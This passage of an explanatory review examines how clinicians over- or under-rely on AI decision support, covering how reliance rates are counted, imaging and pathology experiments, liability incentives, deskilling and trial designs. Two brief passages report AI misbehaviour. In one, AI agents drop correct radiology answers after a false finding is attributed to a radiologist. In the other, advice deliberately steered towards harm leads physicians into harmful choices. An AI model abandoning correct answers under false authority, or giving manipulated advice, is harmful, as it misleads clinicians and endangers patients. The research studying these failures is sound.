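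To investigate the last row, the researchers could ask the doctor a few factual questions about the chart and let her correct any mistakes. If she then switched to the intensive treatment, a factual error would probably explain her first choice. If she kept her choice, the researchers could check her earlier answer about the patient's *u*. An answer of 0.5 would mean she had misunderstood the patient, but if she had correctly answered 0.95, she may have been applying her own view of disability. The researchers should also repeat some cases in disguise, because people sometimes change their answers to hard questions for no clear reason, as they did in the kidney studies.

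Asking doctors for all these numbers might make them think more carefully than usual. The researchers could test this by leaving the questions out for some doctors and comparing their choices with the others'. Doctors might also adjust their estimates to justify a decision they had already made, so they should give the estimates before they see the advice or choose a treatment.

A second stage could take place in a simulated ward, with an actor playing the patient's husband. He would know what she had said about disability but would mention it only if the doctor asked. The researchers could randomly choose which doctors see the software's recommendation before meeting him, to test whether early advice makes doctors less likely to ask.

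## When clinicians follow wrong advice or reject right advice

Some tasks in other specialties have clearer right answers than sepsis dosing, so researchers can count how often clinicians follow wrong machine advice (over-reliance) and how often they reject right advice (under-reliance).

### Counting both kinds of mistake

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that a clinician follows, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right recommendations that she rejects. For example, three doctors might each decide whether the same 100 patients have sepsis, using software that gives the right answer for 80 of them.

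| Doctor | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 of 80 (0%) | 80 |
| Agrees selectively | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 80 |
| Never agrees | 0 of 20 (0%) | 80 of 80 (100%) | 20 |

If a researcher reported only over-reliance, the third doctor would look best, although she is wrong about 80 patients. If he reported only accuracy, the first two would look the same, though they may do different amounts of harm. Suppose the software's 20 mistakes are all missed cases of sepsis, and the 16 right recommendations that the second doctor rejects are all to withhold antibiotics. The first doctor then misses 20 septic patients, while the second misses four and gives 16 people antibiotics they don't need. Most doctors would prefer the second doctor's mistakes.

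Neither rate shows that the advice caused the mistake, because the clinician might have made it anyway. Some researchers therefore count only "negative consultations", in which a clinician has the right answer but changes it to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. To count these, they need the clinician's answer without the advice.

All these measures need a standard for what is right, usually an answer key or an expert panel, that seldom reflects a particular patient's values. A doctor who is good at spotting a misread scan may still miss advice that does not suit the patient's values, so the rates below may not apply to that kind of mistake.

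### Experience and wrong advice

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarises a well-known experiment on over-reliance that Dratsch and colleagues ran in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast scan looks, and saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The experimenters had made the suggested rating wrong in 12 of the 40 cases.

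Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience clearly helped radiologists overrule wrong suggestions, but it made little difference to how often they rejected right ones, which both groups did in about a fifth of cases.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which medical students deferred to incorrect AI advice more than experienced primary care doctors did. One of the researchers suggested that experts can check the AI's explanation against what they already know, while novices may treat it as part of the evidence.

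Even skilled clinicians can do worse with software advice. Roy and colleagues cite an older analysis of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The software raised the share of cancers found by the readers who were worst at telling cancer from healthy tissue by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered the share found by the six best readers by 14.5 points. A hospital that looked only at the average might not notice that its best readers had become worse.

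In another experiment that Roy and colleagues cite, clinicians received the same advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Wrong advice made them less accurate under either label, so the problem is not limited to advice they believe comes from a machine.

Software can also defer to people. Roy and colleagues tested AI agents on radiology questions, then gave them a false finding. The most advanced of four models abandoned a correct answer in 10 of 13 cases when the finding came as a statement attributed to a radiologist, but in one of 13 when an image-analysis tool returned it. The pilot was very small, and the two findings differed in format as well as source. Still, a hospital should not assume that an AI system will keep a correct answer when a radiologist is wrong.

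### Learning from patients' results

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors stop following bad advice once they see how their patients fare. Across two experiments, 223 physicians each decided whether to give an experimental drug to 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

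In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, the drug worked equally well for patients labelled highly sensitive to it and for the others. In both groups, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered. Physicians nevertheless treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, giving it 69.5 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others. Vinas and colleagues put the correct answer at 50 for both groups, the difference between the treated and untreated recovery rates.

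The physicians' results seemed to confirm the labels because the physicians had followed them. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of the first group received the drug. A physician could discover the error only by comparing the recovery rates of treated patients in the two groups.

Even then, a typical physician treated only about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other, so about one physician in six would see the two recovery rates differ by 20 points or more by chance alone. A physician who began with some trust in the label had little reason to stop trusting it after 60 patients. The first experiment is therefore weaker evidence of a failure to learn than it appears.

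The results of the second experiment are harder to explain away. 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so its true effectiveness was zero. The 118 physicians still treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 for the two groups. On average, each physician saw about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients, who recovered at much the same rate. If the drug had worked as well as the physicians thought, the difference in recovery rates would have been obvious.

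The physicians may have rated how many treated patients recovered, rather than how many more recovered than without treatment. Their ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70, the recovery rate among treated patients, in both experiments. If so, part of the error might come from how they understood the question.

Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the label could have been sensible, since the physicians knew nothing else about the disease and had not been warned that the classification was untested. The participants were recruited online, said they were doctors, and had no patient histories to consult. But in a real hospital, unlike in the experiment, results arrive weeks later and in no particular order, which makes a useless label even harder to detect.

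### Why the rates differ

Published rates of over-reliance vary widely, and much of the variation comes from how researchers count it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) reported a rate of about 7%. They asked 28 pathology professionals, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the same people repeated the task with estimates from a working AI model.

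An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assisted answers, a participant who had been correct followed the AI to an incorrect answer. In another 29, a participant who had been incorrect followed it to a correct one.

The 7% is 38 divided by all 560 answers, including those for which the AI was right and over-reliance was impossible. A hypothetical example shows how much the denominator matters. Suppose a clinician sees 100 cases and the advice is wrong in 30 of them. On her own, she would get 24 of those 30 right. After seeing the advice, she gives up the right answer in 12 of those 24 cases and stays wrong in the six she would have got wrong anyway.

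| What the researcher counts | Rate |
|---|---|
| Right answers abandoned, out of all cases | 12 of 100 (12%) |
| Right answers abandoned, out of cases with wrong advice | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| Right answers abandoned, out of cases with wrong advice that she would have got right | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| All wrong answers, out of cases with wrong advice | 18 of 30 (60%) |

Rosbach and colleagues used the first of these measures, and the figures from the mammography experiment correspond to the last. Comparing the two results therefore does not show that radiologists are ten times as susceptible to wrong advice as pathologists.

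The pathology figure may also include ordinary inconsistency in the pathologists' estimates. Everyone worked unaided first and with the AI second, and no group worked unaided twice, so a pathologist who wrote 27% in the first round and 23% in the second could have changed her mind without any help. The result also depends on the measure. The AI reduced the average error, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when participants had no time limit, even though it caused them to lose more right answers than they gained at the 25% line.

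*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different definition. The study compared three systems: an "agentic" version of OpenAI's o3 model, which could search the literature and use other tools while the reader watched; o3 without tools; and the older GPT-4o. Three physicians reviewed answers to 315 cases with images. In one case, the agentic system first chose adenosine for a woman with a racing heart, then identified that she had asthma, looked up a guideline and changed to a safer drug.

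In a study by Yan and colleagues, physicians preferred the agentic system's reasoning in 84% of cases, most often because it cited guidelines or papers. They also ranked the three systems' final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. The study counted it as over-reliance when physicians ranked a system's wrong answer first, and as aversion when they ranked its right answer second or third.

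| System | Wrong answers ranked first | Right answers ranked second or third |
|---|---|---|
| o3 with tools | 23.9% | 4.6% |
| o3 without tools | 27.4% | 52.9% |

The 52.9% figure probably overstates how much physicians distrusted the system without tools. When two systems give the right answer, only one can be ranked first, and the other counts as a case of aversion even if the physician would happily have used it. Similarly, when all three answers are wrong, one must still be ranked first, and that counts as over-reliance. The physicians made no treatment decisions, so the rankings show which answer they liked best rather than what they would have done. Visible sources seem to have helped them choose, but the physicians still ranked the agentic system first in nearly a quarter of the cases it got wrong.

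The share of wrong advice also differs. It was 30% in the mammography experiment and about 65% in the agentic system's cases. Participants who see many mistakes may become suspicious, while a doctor whose software is right 98% of the time may stop checking. Researchers need many wrong answers to measure their effect in a short experiment, so their results may understate over-reliance on software that seldom fails.

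Some mistakes are easier to catch than others. Intensive-care doctors stopped most of the extreme doses in the simulated ward because they could see the doses made no sense. A pathologist, however, cannot check an estimate of 30% tumour cells without counting hundreds of cells. Advice designed to mislead may be even harder to catch. Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* cites a 2026 preprint reporting that 225 physicians made harmful choices in 49.4% of the targeted decisions when the advice had been deliberately steered towards harm, compared with 2.0% when the advice was aligned.

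### When assistance improves decisions

Researchers can find out whether wrong advice causes harm by deliberately giving it to clinicians. To judge whether assistance is worthwhile, they have to test it with the mixture of right and wrong advice that a real system gives.

In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 92 physicians to work through written cases with either GPT-4 and conventional resources or conventional resources alone. The questions were about management: what to test, what to prescribe and how to talk to the patient. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher on an expert marking scheme and spent about two minutes longer on each case. GPT-4 alone scored about as well as the physicians who used it.

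In the Chinese lung cancer study, too, physicians wrote fuller treatment strategies with the software than without it. But Wang and colleagues also scored the software's own strategies for 40 of the cases, and these averaged 19 points higher than the assisted physicians' strategies, despite being shorter. This could be under-reliance on a large scale, or the physicians may have left out things they considered obvious.

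On the stricter test of patients' outcomes, the Kenyan trial found no significant difference in treatment failure. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with assistance, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Fourteen patients in the assisted group and 17 in the unassisted group died or were hospitalized, which is too few to compare.

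*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that reviewers examined 2,000 consultations and judged the officers' diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate more often in the assisted group, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. Consultations took a median of 11 minutes in both groups. However, assisted officers identified fewer patients as at risk of diabetes. This could be due to chance, because the researchers tested many outcomes without correcting for the number of tests.

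Under-reliance, along with the low failure rate in both groups, may help to explain why better plans did not lead to clearly better outcomes. The software raised a red alert when it classified something in the record as wrong or harmful. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in only 195 of the 1,000 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's decision about the advice unjustified in 716 cases.

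These totals imply at least 439 cases of under-reliance, in which the panel thought an officer had no good reason for holding back from safe advice. This minimum assumes that all 195 officers who followed the advice fully were wrong to do so, and that the 82 less satisfactory pieces of advice all fell among the other unjustified decisions. Some officers may have had reasons that were not recorded, such as a patient who could not afford a test. Over-reliance also happens in Kenyan clinics. In the earlier review of records there, more than half of the harmful recommendations ended up in the final notes.

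Few other studies show whether patients benefit. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review, found that only five of 11 studies measured patient outcomes. In *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, Jain, Wu and Wang (2026) still describe the effects on clinical decisions and patient outcomes as uncertain.

### Liability and workload

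A doctor may also agree with the software because disagreeing is risky or slow. In a 2026 experiment, 282 mock jurors considered the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that an AI system had flagged. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty when he had read the scan once, with the AI's result available, compared with 53% when he had first read it alone and then again with the AI. The patient suffered the same injury in both versions. These percentages may not hold in court, where jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. Still, doctors may well think of such cases when deciding whether to overrule the software.

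Liability for rejecting right advice encourages doctors to agree with the software, but how strongly depends on what happens to doctors who follow wrong advice. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 60% chance that the software is wrong, and either mistake would harm the patient equally. She should overrule it. But suppose a court would find against her 75% of the time if she wrongly overruled the software, and only 30% of the time if she wrongly followed it. Overruling then carries a 0.4 × 0.75 = 30% chance of losing a case, and following carries a 0.6 × 0.30 = 18% chance. She can lower her legal risk by following the software, even though she believes that is worse for her patient. If courts treated the two mistakes alike, she would no longer have this incentive.

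Jurors were more tolerant of the second reading, which gives hospitals a legal reason to have clinicians record their own view first. But reading twice takes longer, and hospitals often buy such software to save time.

Time pressure had a mixed effect in the pathology study. Participants judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown. They abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times out of 280 in each case. But with the countdown they moved further towards the AI's estimate, covering 54% of the distance rather than 48% on Rosbach and colleagues' measure. In the 19 timed cases of over-reliance, their answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 in the untimed ones. Nineteen cases is a small sample, and a countdown does not closely reproduce the pressure of a long list of waiting patients.

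More experienced participants relied less on the AI. Participants who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so a doctor's confidence in an AI-assisted answer is weak evidence that she has checked it.

Heavy workloads can also cause under-reliance. A nurse who hears dozens of false alarms in a shift may start dismissing every alarm, including real ones, a problem called alert fatigue. If the hospital responds by making alerts harder to dismiss, it could reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance, so it would need to measure both rates to know whether patients were safer.

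### Loss of skill

Clinicians can only catch the machine's mistakes while they can still do the task themselves. Budzyń and colleagues warned that they may lose this ability in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). They studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible adenomas, which are growths that can turn into bowel cancer. They compared only colonoscopies performed without the software, in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before its introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

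The doctors were experienced, and a drop of six percentage points could mean missed cancers. But nobody assigned patients at random to the two periods, and critics pointed out that the workload had changed too. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those done with the software, up from 795 in the first. Tired or hurried doctors would find fewer adenomas even if they had lost no skill.

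Another of the study's figures supports the critics. In the second period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier unaided rate. Randomised trials have generally found that such software increases detection. If it did so here, something other than lost skill, such as healthier patients or rushed examinations, probably lowered detection in the second period. Lost skill could still have added to the drop. To separate the two, researchers would need a group of doctors who worked in the same months and had never used the software.

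### Repeated use

Most experiments on reliance last a single session, and a doctor on her first day with a system may behave differently from one who has used it for a year. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 dealt in any way with changes in behaviour over repeated use.

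They define four effects for a given point in time, each comparing the results of clinicians with different histories. The table uses invented figures for the percentage of correct decisions after six months.

| Clinician's history | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Never had assistance | 70% |
| Receives it today for the first time | 78% |
| Has had it throughout and still has it | 74% |
| Had it throughout but loses it today | 64% |

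The immediate effect compares first-time users with clinicians who have never had assistance, and here it is a gain of 8 points. The habituation effect compares long-term users with first-time users and is a loss of 4 points. These add up to the global effect, a gain of 4 points for long-term users over clinicians who never had assistance. The skilling effect, which the colonoscopy study needed to measure, compares clinicians who have just lost the software with those who never had it, and is a loss of 6 points.

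A single-session experiment measures only the immediate effect, so in this example it would show twice the benefit that the hospital eventually gets. It also would not show what happens when the software fails. In other cases, it could understate the value of a good system, because doctors who distrust the system at first may learn which of its recommendations to accept.

A longer trial does not solve the problem if each clinician has assistance for a random half of her patients, because using the software can also affect her unaided decisions about the other half. Suppose her unaided accuracy had fallen from 70% before the software was introduced to 64%, and her assisted accuracy were 74%. The trial would show a gain of 10 points, although the true gain over never having introduced the software would be 4.

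Wang and Baiocchi therefore propose assigning whole clinicians at random. Some always have assistance, some never do, and the rest start or stop at different times. The estimates are less precise for a given number of clinicians, and the method assumes that the software stays the same throughout, which is rarely true of language models. It also assumes that one clinician's behaviour does not depend on whether her colleagues have the software, though doctors on the same ward talk to each other. A hospital group introducing a system in stages could approximate the design by randomising the order in which clinicians start and later scheduling periods without the software for some of them.
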